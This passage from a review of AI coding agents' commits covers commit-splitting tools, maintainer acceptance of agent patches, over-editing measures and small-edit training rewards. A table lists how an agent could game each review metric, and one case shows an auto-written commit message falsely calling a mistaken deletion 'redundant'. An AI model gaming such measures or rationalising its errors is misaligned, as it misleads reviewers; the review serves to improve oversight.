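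| Edits applied | Available backend | Default | Does the program load? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | `local` | `local` | Yes |
| B only | `sqlite` | `local` | No |
| C only | `local` | `sqlite` | No |
| B and C | `sqlite` | `sqlite` | Yes |

If B and C are in separate commits, the program fails after whichever comes first. A can safely go in its own commit, so the best split is A, then B and C together.

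Two worse splits of the three edits get the same scores. One puts each edit in its own commit, so the program breaks partway through. The other puts all three in one commit, which is harder to read but always loads. Measured against the best split, both place two of the three edits correctly and have an adjusted Rand index of 0. The scores therefore don't distinguish a split that breaks the program from one that is only too coarse. They also don't depend on the order of the commits, which can determine whether the code loads.

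### Keeping the code runnable

Broken intermediate versions matter because programmers use intermediate versions to find bugs. The Linux kernel's guidelines require the kernel to build and run after every patch in a series, which lets developers find the source of a bug with `git bisect`. This tool tests a version halfway through the history, discards the half that can't contain the cause, and repeats. It needs about three tests for eight commits, but testing a version that doesn't load gives little information about where the bug began.

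Jiang and colleagues built RucTangle to prevent such breaks. It works as follows:

1. An agent reads the change and the project, groups the edits by purpose, and proposes an order and a message for each commit.
2. RucTangle confirms that the plan uses every edit once. It then applies the commits one by one and checks that the code is runnable after each.
3. If a version fails, RucTangle first tries a different order.
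4. If that doesn't help, an agent sees the error and revises the groups or the order. It gets up to two attempts.
5. As a last resort, RucTangle merges the failing commit with the next one, and continues merging until the code runs.

Suppose the agent proposes A, B and C as separate commits. The check fails after B, and if the agent moves C ahead of B, the check fails after C instead. The agent can fix this by combining B and C in one commit. It could also split B, so that it adds `sqlite`, switches the default and then removes `local` in separate commits. The program would run after each one, but three commits for one small purpose may not be any easier to review.

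The projects are all in Python, and a version counts as "runnable" if the testing tool pytest can find and load its tests, even if those tests then fail. An agent could pass this check while putting the to-do list's `move_task` function in one commit and the call with the swapped positions in the next, because the code loads after each commit. Only the grouping by purpose would keep the two halves of that delocalized defect together.

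#### Results on 131 agent-written changes

Jiang and colleagues tested RucTangle on 131 changes written by Claude Opus 4.6, with a median of 350 added and 26 deleted lines. They compared it with Atomizer, two mechanical rules, and an open-source splitting tool called Armchr.

| Method | Runnable after every commit | Mean number of commits | Tests that broke temporarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| One commit per file | 72.5% | 11.2 | 20.9% |
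| One commit per block of changed lines | 62.6% | 29.7 | 32.4% |
| Armchr | 79.4% | 6.5 | 16.4% |
| Atomizer | 73.8% | 7.5 | 20.7% |
| RucTangle | 100% | 8.6 | 1.7% |

Between 20.6% and 37.4% of the other methods' histories had at least one version that wouldn't load. Every version loaded in 100% of RucTangle's histories, but this is less impressive because its last step merges commits until the history is runnable. The finished code loads, so merging always works eventually, even if it leaves only one commit.

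More importantly, only one of RucTangle's 131 histories (0.8%) was a single commit, compared with 7.1% of Armchr's and 3.2% of Atomizer's. RucTangle's median was eight commits, so it kept the code runnable while still splitting the changes. A fairer comparison would give the other methods the same merging step and then count their commits. Atomizer was also at some disadvantage, since Jiang and colleagues had to adapt it to Python and add a way to order its groups.

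The last column gives the average share of tests that passed on the finished code but went from passing to failing at some commit in the sequence. RucTangle doesn't use test results to choose its commits, so its low figure isn't guaranteed in the same way. But some of the gap probably comes from the loading check, since a test can't pass if it can't load.

When a change is split into eight commits, one of them may still contain much of the work. On average, 55% of the tests that the change fixed began to pass at a single commit. The other methods concentrated the fixes more, at 61% to 74%. Making one commit per block of changed lines still gave 61%, so having more commits doesn't necessarily spread the functionality more evenly.

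### Whether the split helps someone fix a bug

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether split histories are useful, in an evaluation they call TangleEval. They collected 453 agent-written changes that broke tests that used to pass. Other AI agents then tried to repair the code, either with no history of the change or with one of the split histories. A repair counted as successful if it fixed all the broken tests and didn't break any others.

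| Repairing model | No history | Armchr | Atomizer | RucTangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 26.9% | 28.8% | 28.8% | 31.3% |
| Nemotron | 30.8% | 31.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |

RucTangle's histories had the largest effect, but only the repairing agents that received them were also told which commit had probably caused the failure. The researchers could identify that commit with `git bisect` because every version in these histories was runnable. No agent received RucTangle's history without this information, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better splitting. Armchr and Atomizer, which offered only the split, added between 0.5 and 1.9 percentage points.

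Four more models each made one attempt at 150 of the repairs. With RucTangle, MiMo-V2.6-Flash's success rate rose from 29.3% to 36.0% and Qwen3.7-Flash's from 50.0% to 53.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stayed at 61.3%, and GPT-6-Luna's fell from 50.0% to 48.7%, a difference of two repairs. Of all six models, those that repaired fewer than a third of the changes without RucTangle gained the most. Stronger models may not need a tidy history to find the fault.

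All six models fixed the original failures more often with RucTangle, but five of them also broke other tests more often. GPT-6-Luna fixed every original failure in 79.3% of attempts, up from 70.7%, but caused new failures in 43.3%, up from 34.0%.

The researchers also randomly merged neighbouring commits to halve the length of 150 histories. Nemotron's success rate fell from 34.9% to 31.8%. The drop is weak evidence that finer splits help, but it could easily be due to chance, and merging also made the suspect commit larger.

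#### A wrong commit message

Commit messages sometimes helped the repairing agents. In one project, an agent had added a call that marked part of a file as processed, but put it too early, so it erased data the program still needed. Qwen3-Coder-Next read the commit message explaining what the call was for and moved the call to the right place. In an attempt without the commit history, it removed the call and broke three other tests.

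In another case, the commit message was wrong. An agent working on poethepoet, a tool for running project tasks, had mistakenly deleted the code that put line breaks at the end of the help text, and eight tests failed. RucTangle correctly isolated the deletion, but the commit message described the line breaks as "redundant". Qwen found the deleted code and repeatedly considered restoring it, but each time it went back to the message and considered whether the tests were wrong instead. It ran out of steps without changing anything. On another attempt, its reasoning was similar, but it restored the code and all eight tests passed.

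This could happen with any tool that writes messages after the changes are made. A model asked to explain a deletion will tend to give a good reason for it, even if the deletion was a mistake. Its explanation might mislead human reviewers too, as Cohen worried author notes would. An agent that splits a change could reduce this risk by labelling its explanations as guesses unless it finds the reason in the original request or a record of the work.

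#### Human reviewers

All the gains in these tests were made by AI agents. Jiang and colleagues note that nobody has yet evaluated whether the histories help people review changes. A reviewer has to notice that there is a problem, whereas the repairing agents started with a known failure and the names of the tests that had failed. Slices did help Tao and Kim's students understand tangled changes, but that experiment tested only good splits. An automatic split with mistakes might help less, or even hide a defect.

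### Splitting afterwards or planning first

All these methods start from a finished change. Lin and colleagues chose this approach because commits made during the work can be messy for other reasons, such as the agent misunderstanding a request and having to correct its work later. This makes the test cleaner, but the results don't show how well agents organise commits as they go.

Much of the practical advice is to plan first. GitHub's *Stack AI-generated code in pull requests* recommends designing the layers of a feature before generating any code, putting the foundations at the bottom, and reviewing each layer before starting the next. GitHub's *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack* splits a 1,721-line product search feature into four pull requests, covering the data, the search service, the chat and the display. Watanabe and colleagues suggest giving agents small,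 self-contained tasks or planning a sequence of smaller pull requests. *Pomona* (2026) describes a system at Bloomberg in which agents make small improvements to code quality. Its instructions set a target of about 10 changed lines and require larger changes to be split. That target suits cleanup work but would be hard to meet for a new feature.

Adapt's *Build Wide, Ship Narrow* recommends the opposite order. The programmer still plans the design, but has the agent build the whole feature and tries it out with users before splitting it "along the boundaries the code revealed". The argument is that writing code now takes little effort, so it makes sense to find out whether a feature is worth having before anyone reviews it. The boundaries may also be clearer once the code exists. For instance, a plan might put B and C in different layers because nobody had noticed that they depend on each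 other.

None of these sources compares planned commits with commits split afterwards, and there appears to be no published experiment on whether reviewers find more defects in the planned ones. Two benchmarks from October 2026 offer indirect evidence about the code itself.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on the same 61 tasks in three ways. The models completed 40.3% of the tasks when they received all the requirements at once, and 51.6% when they received them in stages. Every model improved. When they also received failure reports between stages, they completed 64.1%. Working in stages therefore seems to help agents write correct code, but the benchmark chose the stages, not the agents. Each stage also gave the agent another turn to work on the code, which could explain some of the improvement.

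*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how often agents fail when they build a feature in stages without being told whether earlier stages worked. Ten agents attempted 73 features, each split into two to ten stages. They passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. Some drop is unavoidable because each extra stage is another chance to fail. If each stage had an independent 62.7% chance of success, an agent would get through three stages only 25% of the time.

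More worryingly, errors carried over from one stage to the next. Agents passed the new tests for a stage 70.2% of the time when they had passed the previous stage, but only 22.6% of the time when they had failed it. Hard features probably account for part of that gap, because an agent that struggles with one stage is likely to struggle with the next. But Wang and colleagues found defects inherited from earlier stages in 72.9% of the later stages that failed. In about 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

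This supports GitHub's advice to review the bottom layer before building on it. An agent that writes four layers without a check could produce a tidy stack in which the upper three depend on a mistake in the first. Checking each layer may make the agent wait for a person several times instead of once. Reviewers also still need to look at the layers together, because the two halves of a delocalized defect can be in different layers.

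## Measuring whether edits are needed and whether maintainers would merge them

Most coding benchmarks give an agent credit if its finished code passes a set of tests. An agent that fixes a bug in three lines scores the same as one that rewrites fifty, and the order of the files and the description of the change don't affect the score either. Because a pass rate doesn't measure how easy a change is to review, researchers have tried several other measures.

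### Patches that pass tests but fail review

Whitfill and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review patches from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in open-source Python projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Nearly all of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told which patches came from AI. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for each rejection.

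The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Merge decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR scaled its results to make the acceptance rate for human patches equal 100%.

METR concludes that maintainers wouldn't merge roughly half of the agent patches that pass the tests, even after adjusting for how often they accept human-written patches. Its published averages imply that maintainers accepted about 40% of the agent patches outright. That is 58% of the acceptance rate for human patches, so the adjusted shortfall is closer to 42%. This figure is uncertain because the human rate is based on only 47 patches. If the true human rate is between 54% and 80%, the shortfall is between about a quarter and a half.

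Maintainers could reject a patch for not properly fixing the issue, for breaking other code, or for poor quality, which covered verbosity and ignoring the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 got only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to quality alone. GPT-5 did much worse on quality than Anthropic's recent models.

The first two reasons concern mistakes that the tests missed. Only the third has much to do with reviewability, and even then a maintainer can dislike code that is easy to check. The study is therefore good evidence that passing tests doesn't make a patch ready to merge, but weak evidence about how hard the patches were to review. METR recorded how long each review took, which would have helped show this difficulty, but didn't publish those results.

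Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to feedback. METR expects better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. The human fixes averaged only about 17 changed lines, so the results provide little evidence about large pull requests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

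OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests can also be too strict and reject valid patches, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. METR found little sign of this, as only one of the 27 issues it checked had a valid patch that failed the tests.

#### Written criteria instead of live maintainers

Asking maintainers about every patch is slow, so some benchmarks record maintainers' standards in advance. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes one in which more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A patch must pass tests and meet written criteria for its scope, its style and the tests it includes. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the criteria cover correct behaviour, regressions, a clean build and the project's conventions. Penalising edits outside the task should discourage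 over-editing, but a patch could meet all these criteria and still be hard to review.

A merge also doesn't prove that the code was good. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that, in 182 repositories, merged agent code later needed more corrective maintenance than human code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) concludes that merging is an unreliable sign of quality.

### Removing each block to see whether the tests fail

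A more direct way to find out whether an edit is needed is to remove it. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, introduced a method for this at Microsoft called Delta Residue Attribution:

1. Replay the agent's edits to find out which step wrote each part of the final patch.
2. Divide the patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines. A new file counts as one block.
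3. Restore the old code for one block, leave the rest of the patch in place, and rerun the task's tests.
4. Label the block "needed" if a test now fails and "unneeded" if they all pass.

*Necessity precision* is the number of needed blocks divided by the total number of blocks. Suppose an agent's change to the to-do list has ten blocks of code:

| Blocks | Purpose | Tests after removing one |
|---|---|---|
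| 8 | Move the task, redraw the screen and save the new order | At least one fails |
| 1 | Rename a variable inside an existing function | All pass |
| 1 | Handle a damaged save file | All pass |

Two of the ten blocks are unneeded, so necessity precision is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8.

Renaming the variable is probably over-editing. The code that handles damaged files may be worth keeping, but it counts as unneeded because no test uses a damaged file. The share of unneeded blocks is therefore an upper limit on the real excess, and it depends on how thorough the tests are.

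The score also depends on where the blocks begin and end. All of `move_task` is one block because its lines are adjacent, so ten pointless lines inside it wouldn't lower the score. If the agent had needlessly renamed a function, the definition and the call would be separate blocks. Restoring either alone would break the program, so both would count as needed.

### What 7,660 patches contained

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 successful patches from 18 models, all run through GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Of these patches, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 were for DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

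On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines outside test files as the developer who originally fixed the issue. The ratio is 2.33 when test files are included, but that counts only the agents' tests, because the benchmark stores developers' tests separately from their patches.

The researchers use "extra edits" to mean unneeded blocks and all test edits. They count every test edit because the benchmark restores its own test files before grading, so it can't show whether the agent's tests are needed.

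| Share of extra edits | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 61% | 26% |
| Code | 21% | 58% |
| Documentation | 13% | 12% |

When only code is counted, average necessity precision on SWE-bench Verified was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers did, four showed no clear difference, and three versions of Gemini Flash left more. On DeepSWE, the averages were 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers.

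These averages overstate how tidy both groups are on larger changes, because a patch with a single code block always scores 1 and half of the developers' patches had only one. Among SWE-bench Verified patches with at least two code blocks, agents averaged about 0.75 and developers 0.73. If every block counts equally, 26% of the agents' code blocks and 33% of the developers' were unneeded.

The amount of unneeded code varied a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified tasks (80.6% and 81.4%), but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. Across all models, the share of tasks solved had no clear relationship with necessity, but on DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (a rank correlation of −0.59 between solving tasks and necessity). A benchmark that reports only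 solved tasks would not show these differences in unneeded code.

#### Why a stricter check reverses the comparison

The tests missed a lot of wanted behaviour, so Goel and colleagues added a second check. For each code block that the tests marked as unneeded, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote small programs to call the affected code. The researchers ran these programs on the agent's full patch, the same patch without the block, and the developer's patch. If the developer's version behaved like the full patch, they reclassified the block as needed.

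In the to-do list example, suppose the developer's version also handles damaged save files. The agent's block that handles them would then count as needed, and necessity precision would rise from 0.8 to 0.9.

| What makes a code block needed | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| Tests fail without it, or it produces the same behaviour as the developer's patch | 0.925 | 0.970 |
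| Tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 |

The second rule puts agents 4.5 percentage points behind developers instead of 2.3 points ahead, partly because it treats the developer's patch as the standard for what is wanted. Any developer's block that changes behaviour automatically matches that patch, so developers get the same score under the second and third rules. An agent's block has to match the developer's decisions, so a sensible safeguard that the developer didn't think of counts as unneeded.

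The first rule has the opposite problem. It treats code for untested situations as excess, but developers often write such code. The data therefore don't show whether agents over-edit more than developers.

More importantly for reviewers, 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks changed what the program did, for instance by raising an error on inputs that used to work. Reviewers can't safely skim these blocks, because someone has to decide whether each change is acceptable.

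### Where unneeded code comes from and what removes it

Agents rarely left unneeded code behind from investigating a bug, such as a line that prints a value. Of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks, 154 (4%) came from steps that explored, reproduced or probed the problem, while 83% came from steps that wrote the fix and 11% from steps that revised it. The method credits each block to the last step that touched it, so it may miss some debugging code that the agent later edited. Still, telling agents to clean up after debugging would probably remove little of the unneeded code.

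Stopping earlier doesn't help much either. Goel and colleagues took patches that agents had kept editing after their own tests first passed, and rolled them back to that point. Average necessity precision rose only from 0.700 to 0.710, because most of the unneeded code was already there.

Two other methods remove more. In a *self-audit*, a model reviews the finished diff, usually its own, and removes every block it can't justify. *Pruning* removes a block whenever the tests still pass without it. The version below uses the agent's tests and the project's existing ones, because the benchmark's tests for the new behaviour wouldn't exist in real work. Precision is the share of removed blocks that were unneeded, and recall is the share of unneeded blocks that the method removed. For both, the stricter check determines which blocks were unneeded.

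| | Self-audit | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Patches covered | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Unneeded blocks removed | 813 | about 400 |
| Needed blocks removed | 425 | about 463 |
| Precision | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Recall | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Patches that still worked | 98.2% | 89.1% |

Pruning finds nearly twice the share of unneeded code, but more than half of what it removes is needed. Its 89.1% survival rate also makes it look safer than it is, because 1,468 of the 2,495 patches had only one code block, which the method never removes. All the failures must therefore come from the other 1,027 patches, so pruning broke roughly a quarter of those.

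Removing needed code can be worse for a reviewer than leaving clutter, because a diff doesn't show a missing safeguard. A safer way to prune might be to give the agent a list of blocks that no test requires and have it delete, test or explain each one. Goel and colleagues didn't try this, but they did look at removing only the blocks that both methods picked. This kept 98.3% of patches working, with 67.7% precision and only 27.1% recall.

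#### Whether agents' tests are useful

If most of the extra lines are tests, a reviewer would be wrong to treat them as padding, because the agents' tests catch many bugs. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code for 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the project's existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

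But a test can catch a bug planted later without demonstrating the original fix. Only 8.7% of the patches with test edits had a recorded test that failed before the fix and passed afterwards. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which studied agents' fixes for slow code, found that in most merged fixes the added tests also passed on the unfixed code. Slow code usually gives the right answer, so an ordinary test passes whether or not the code became faster. Only one fix in nine included a performance test. An agent can help by reporting that a test failed on the old code, or by giving the running times before and after a speed improvement.

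Agents' tests can also prevent pruning from removing unneeded code. In a simulation, this happened with 22.7% of the unneeded blocks because the tests checked behaviour that nobody had requested.

### Treating size as excess

Three months before the Microsoft study, *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) examined patches from 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified. All 28 systems changed more lines than developers did, and the median system changed 2.2 times as many. That is close to the Microsoft study's 2.33, but Luo and colleagues interpreted the difference as verbosity. They acknowledged that tests and leftover scripts inflated some totals but didn't check whether each edit was needed.

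Their percentages are also averages of per-task ratios, so a few huge patches for tiny fixes can dominate them. One system averaged 15,143% more changed lines than developers, and 320 of its 341 successful patches contained tests or scripts. At least some of the extra material was code, since the median system increased *cyclomatic complexity*, a count of the separate paths through the code, by 44% more than developers did.

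Luo and colleagues report that prompts for minimal edits barely help. Systems explicitly instructed to keep changes small exceeded developers' line counts by 209%, compared with 191% for systems without that instruction. The instruction could still have some effect, because nobody ran the same system with and without it. The systems also used different models and methods, and their designers may have added the instruction because their patches were too long.

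Asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten finished patches from four of the systems reduced their average excess from 242% to 18%, but it also reduced the number of solved tasks from 1,300 to 1,158.

The researchers then trained a small model, RECAP, to rewrite long patches as short ones. It cut the average excess to 4%, and the number of solved tasks rose to 1,328. RECAP repaired 121 patches that had failed but broke 93 that had worked. A version that kept a rewrite only if it passed the benchmark's tests solved 1,415 tasks, but those tests wouldn't be available for a new bug.

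RECAP may also remove things that reviewers want. Much of its training material came from developers' patches with the tests stored elsewhere, so it could have learned to leave tests out. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that omitting tests would make a patch shorter but harder to trust. Luo and colleagues themselves warn against optimising a single measure of size. An earlier version of RECAP also shortened patches considerably, but its rewritten patches solved only 276 tasks per system on average, compared with 325 for the original patches.

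### Predicting how much discussion a change will need

A team might want to know which changes will take the most effort to review before anyone opens them. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict this for 33,707 agent-written pull requests in the AIDev dataset. The paper defines effort as the number of reviews and comments, and counts the top 20% as high-effort. The model used only information available at submission, such as the number of changed lines, the file types, the agent and the description length.

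They measured accuracy with *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen high-effort pull request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that isn't high-effort. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Pull requests used for testing | All features | Size only |
|---|---|---|
| Later ones | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| From repositories not used in training | 0.83 | 0.65 |

Size alone predicted effort nearly as well as the full model on later pull requests, but much worse in new repositories. A line limit that works in one project may therefore work poorly in another.

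If a team flagged the 20% of pull requests with the highest scores, it would catch 69% of the high-effort ones. But among pull requests of fewer than 51 lines, only 3.5% of those flagged were high-effort. The model is more useful for finding large, contentious changes than small ones that will cause trouble.

Comments are also a poor measure of how much work it takes to read a change, since a reviewer can approve without commenting after reading it carefully or not at all. A model trained on these records could learn to predict low effort for changes that people tend not to check, such as the many Codex pull requests that merged within a minute.

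Dao and colleagues recommend flagging pull requests with more than 500 added lines and quickly rejecting complex ones that have no plan. They warn that a size limit could unfairly penalise necessary large refactorings, and suggest exceptions for work linked to an issue. Flagging is safer than rejecting, because the model predicts discussion, not the quality of the change.

### What each measure misses

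An agent that learns to score well on any of these measures may do so without making its changes easier to check.

| Measure | What it captures | How an agent could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | How much there is to read | Compress the code, leave out tests or divide one feature among several pull requests |
| Files changed | How widely the change is spread | Put unrelated code in the same file |
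| Necessity precision | Whether tests fail without each block | Put unneeded lines inside needed blocks |
| Predicted effort | How much discussion similar changes received | Split the change or adjust the length of its description |
| Merge verdict | Whether a maintainer finds the change acceptable | Make a faulty change look tidy and familiar |
| Defects found in a timed review | Whether people notice what is wrong | Make mistakes that are easy to spot |

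Necessity precision is probably the best automatic measure of over-editing. Goel and colleagues tested how well it identified agents' code outside the functions that the developer had changed. It had an AUC of 0.72, while block size did no better than guessing (0.48). This is only indirect support, because code outside those functions can be useful. The researchers have also prepared 80 blocks for people to label as required or over-editing, but nobody had labeled them when the paper was published.

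An agent could get a perfect score for necessity and still split, order or explain its changes badly. For example, it could remove every unneeded block but put a function and its call in different pull requests, or list them twelve files apart.

A timed review of known defects covers all four choices, because anything that makes the defects harder to notice should lower the score. To stop an agent from raising its score by making obvious mistakes, researchers can plant the same defects in every version of a change and vary only its form. They also need to count false alarms, or a description that makes reviewers suspicious of everything would look like an improvement. The main drawback is that detecting a modest difference can take far more reviewers than the JPacman experiment had.

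That is too much work to do for every patch, but researchers could use it to test the easier measures. They could take agent-written changes with known defects, remove the blocks that people agree are unneeded, and give each reviewer either the original or the shorter version. If reviewers find more of the same defects in the shorter version, necessity precision would be a reasonable target for training. If they don't, raising it might still save reading time, but it wouldn't make reviewers more likely to catch mistakes.

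## Training models to make smaller and clearer changes

If an agent's training rewards only passing tests, a clear patch and a sprawling one that both pass earn the same score. Several research teams have added a reward for small edits. This works well on single functions, but there is little evidence that it works on whole repositories. Other teams have trained models to write answers that people can check more easily, though mostly on maths problems.

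### What a test-only reward leaves out

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and making the behaviour in its better attempts more likely. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DiDPO*, report that most such methods for coding agents score the final result or each step, without looking inside the diff. A common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) works like this:

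1. The model makes several attempts at the same task. A coding agent's attempt can include reading files, editing them and running code.
2. A program runs the tests on the finished code. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the attempt's *advantage*.
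4. Training makes everything the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and everything it wrote in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li²SAO*, describe a recipe of this kind, which they used to train a model on maths problems with a Python tool. The reward comes only at the end of an attempt, and every word the model wrote gets the same advantage. With their formula, four invented attempts at a coding task would score as follows:

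| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, changes 10 lines | 1 | +0.87 |
| Passes, changes 60 lines | 1 | +0.87 |
| Fails, changes 10 lines | 0 | −0.87 |
| Fails, changes 60 lines | 0 | −0.87 |

If all four attempts passed, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the group however much the patches differed.

DiDPO gives more detailed feedback by finding similar pieces of code in different attempts and comparing how those attempts turned out. But this feedback is based only on outcomes, so a needless rename in a passing attempt can earn credit.

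#### Edits that grow during training

A reward based only on passing tests can lead a model to make larger edits. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair short programs and rewarded only correct repairs. The models fixed more programs as training went on, but their edits also grew, until the number of changed lines exceeded 60% of the length of the original program.

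In one example, a function was supposed to round halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15, but it rounded them the wrong way. The model trained only for correctness rewrote the whole function, and its version mishandled negative halves and no longer worked on empty text. Ke and colleagues trained another model for both correctness and small edits, and it fixed the bug by changing two lines.

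*PreciseCoder* (2026) reports the same pattern, and also that models trained only on tests increasingly "fixed" programs that had no bugs. A model can pass a function's tests by rewriting the function without finding the mistake, and the reward doesn't favor the more careful approach.

These experiments used small models and short programs. They don't show that commercial agents over-edit for this reason, or that these agents over-edit more than people do. Goel and colleagues found that about the same share of agents' and developers' code was needed to pass the tests.

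### Rewarding small edits

Ke and colleagues had a model insert bugs into correct programs, producing 10,242 buggy programs in Python and 11,200 in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. In training, an incorrect repair received a reward of 0, and a correct one received 1 minus a small penalty. The penalty was larger for repairs that changed more lines than the other correct repairs in the same group of attempts. It applied only when most attempts in the group were correct, so that it wouldn't interfere with learning to fix the bug.

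The last column below counts repairs that passed and changed no more lines than the reference fix. The results are for the larger of the two models.

| Language and training | Repairs that passed | Passed with a minimal edit |
|---|---|---|
| Python, before training | 86.3% | 60.7% |
| Python, correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% |
| Python, edit-aware | 91.2% | 81.6% |
| Verilog, before training | 57.4% | 36.7% |
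| Verilog, correctness only | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Verilog, edit-aware | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Edit-aware training made edits much smaller here without consistently reducing correctness. The smaller model lost 1.5 percentage points of correctness on Python and gained 4.7 on Verilog. Raising the coefficient of the edit penalty from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the larger model's Python pass rate from 91.2% to 88.8% and produced fewer minimal repairs. *PreciseCoder* argues that rewarding small edits reduces correctness, which seems to be true of strong penalties but not necessarily of weak ones.

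#### Training on known fixes

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) compared several training methods in *When Models Edit Too Much*. They inserted one to ten bugs into each of 4,141 Python programs and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to fix them. They measured *excess edit distance*, the share of the code that the model changed minus the share that the reference fix changed. The reward was −0.2 for a failed repair and 0.1 minus the excess edit distance for a passing one.

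The table shows results on types of bug that weren't in the training data. The last column shows scores on a test of general coding ability, where the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Training method | Repairs that passed | Excess edit distance | General coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying minimal fixes | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Preferring the smaller of two passing repairs | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
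| Reinforcement learning, correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning with the edit penalty | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model trained to copy minimal fixes did well on familiar kinds of bug, where 93.2% of its repairs passed, but it seems to have memorised those kinds. Reinforcement learning with the edit penalty gave the best combination of small edits and correct repairs.

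The data probably help explain why the fixes became correct more often as well as smaller. The researchers made every bug by altering a correct function, so undoing the alteration is both the smallest fix and a correct one. A real bug may need a larger fix, and a model that has learned to change as little as possible might patch only the symptom.

Asking a model for small edits also helps. Zhu and colleagues tested 50 combinations of models and settings with and without an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible. The instruction reduced average excess edit distance from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the pass rate by 2.3 points. This is better evidence than Luo and colleagues' comparison of different systems. The test covered only single functions, but adding a sentence to a prompt takes little effort, so teams should try it before training a model.

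#### Giving more weight to code that should stay

*PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changes how a model learns from examples instead of using a reward. Ordinary training on examples penalizes a model when it gives a low probability to a word or symbol in the correct answer. Yang and colleagues lined up 1,535 buggy programs with their fixed versions and doubled the penalty wherever the fixed code matched the buggy code, to train the model more strongly to keep code that didn't need to change. They also trained it on small fixes before large ones.

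They tested three models on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. Edit distance here is the average number of characters changed in repairs that passed.

| Model | Passed, standard training → PAFT | Edit distance, standard training → PAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.2% → 13.0% | 101.8 → 68.6 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 6.8% → 10.1% | 110.2 → 78.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 6.1% → 10.1% | 93.5 → 80.7 |

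The paper's headline figure of 65.6% is a relative improvement, equivalent to the last model's gain of four percentage points. The extra weight accounts for only part of that gain, since adding it to the rest of the method raised the pass rate from 8.3% to 10.1%. Quadrupling the penalty instead of doubling it lowered the pass rate to 8.2%, perhaps because the model copied too much.

### From single functions to repositories

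Some evidence suggests that a preference for small edits carries over to unfamiliar code. Zhu and colleagues tested their Python-trained models on Defects4J bugs. After training, the smaller model's average edit fell from 51.9 to 35.3 tokens (words and symbols), while its pass rate barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. However, each bug needed a change to only one method, and the model solved very few of the tasks. Yang and colleagues told their models which file contained the bug, and they warn against treating their results as evidence about repairs across a repository.

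Luo and colleagues did train on repository patches. They gave RECAP, their patch-shortening model, 5,540 examples:

- 1,227 pairs of longer and shorter solutions to programming problems
- 533 tangled commits, each paired with the bug fix inside it
- 3,780 examples based on developers' patches, most of them pairing a patch with a longer version by a language model

In 328 of the examples, the patch was already short and the right answer was to leave it unchanged. RECAP first learned to copy the short versions. It then learned to prefer developers' patches to longer ones it had written, which restored some of the correctness lost in the first stage.

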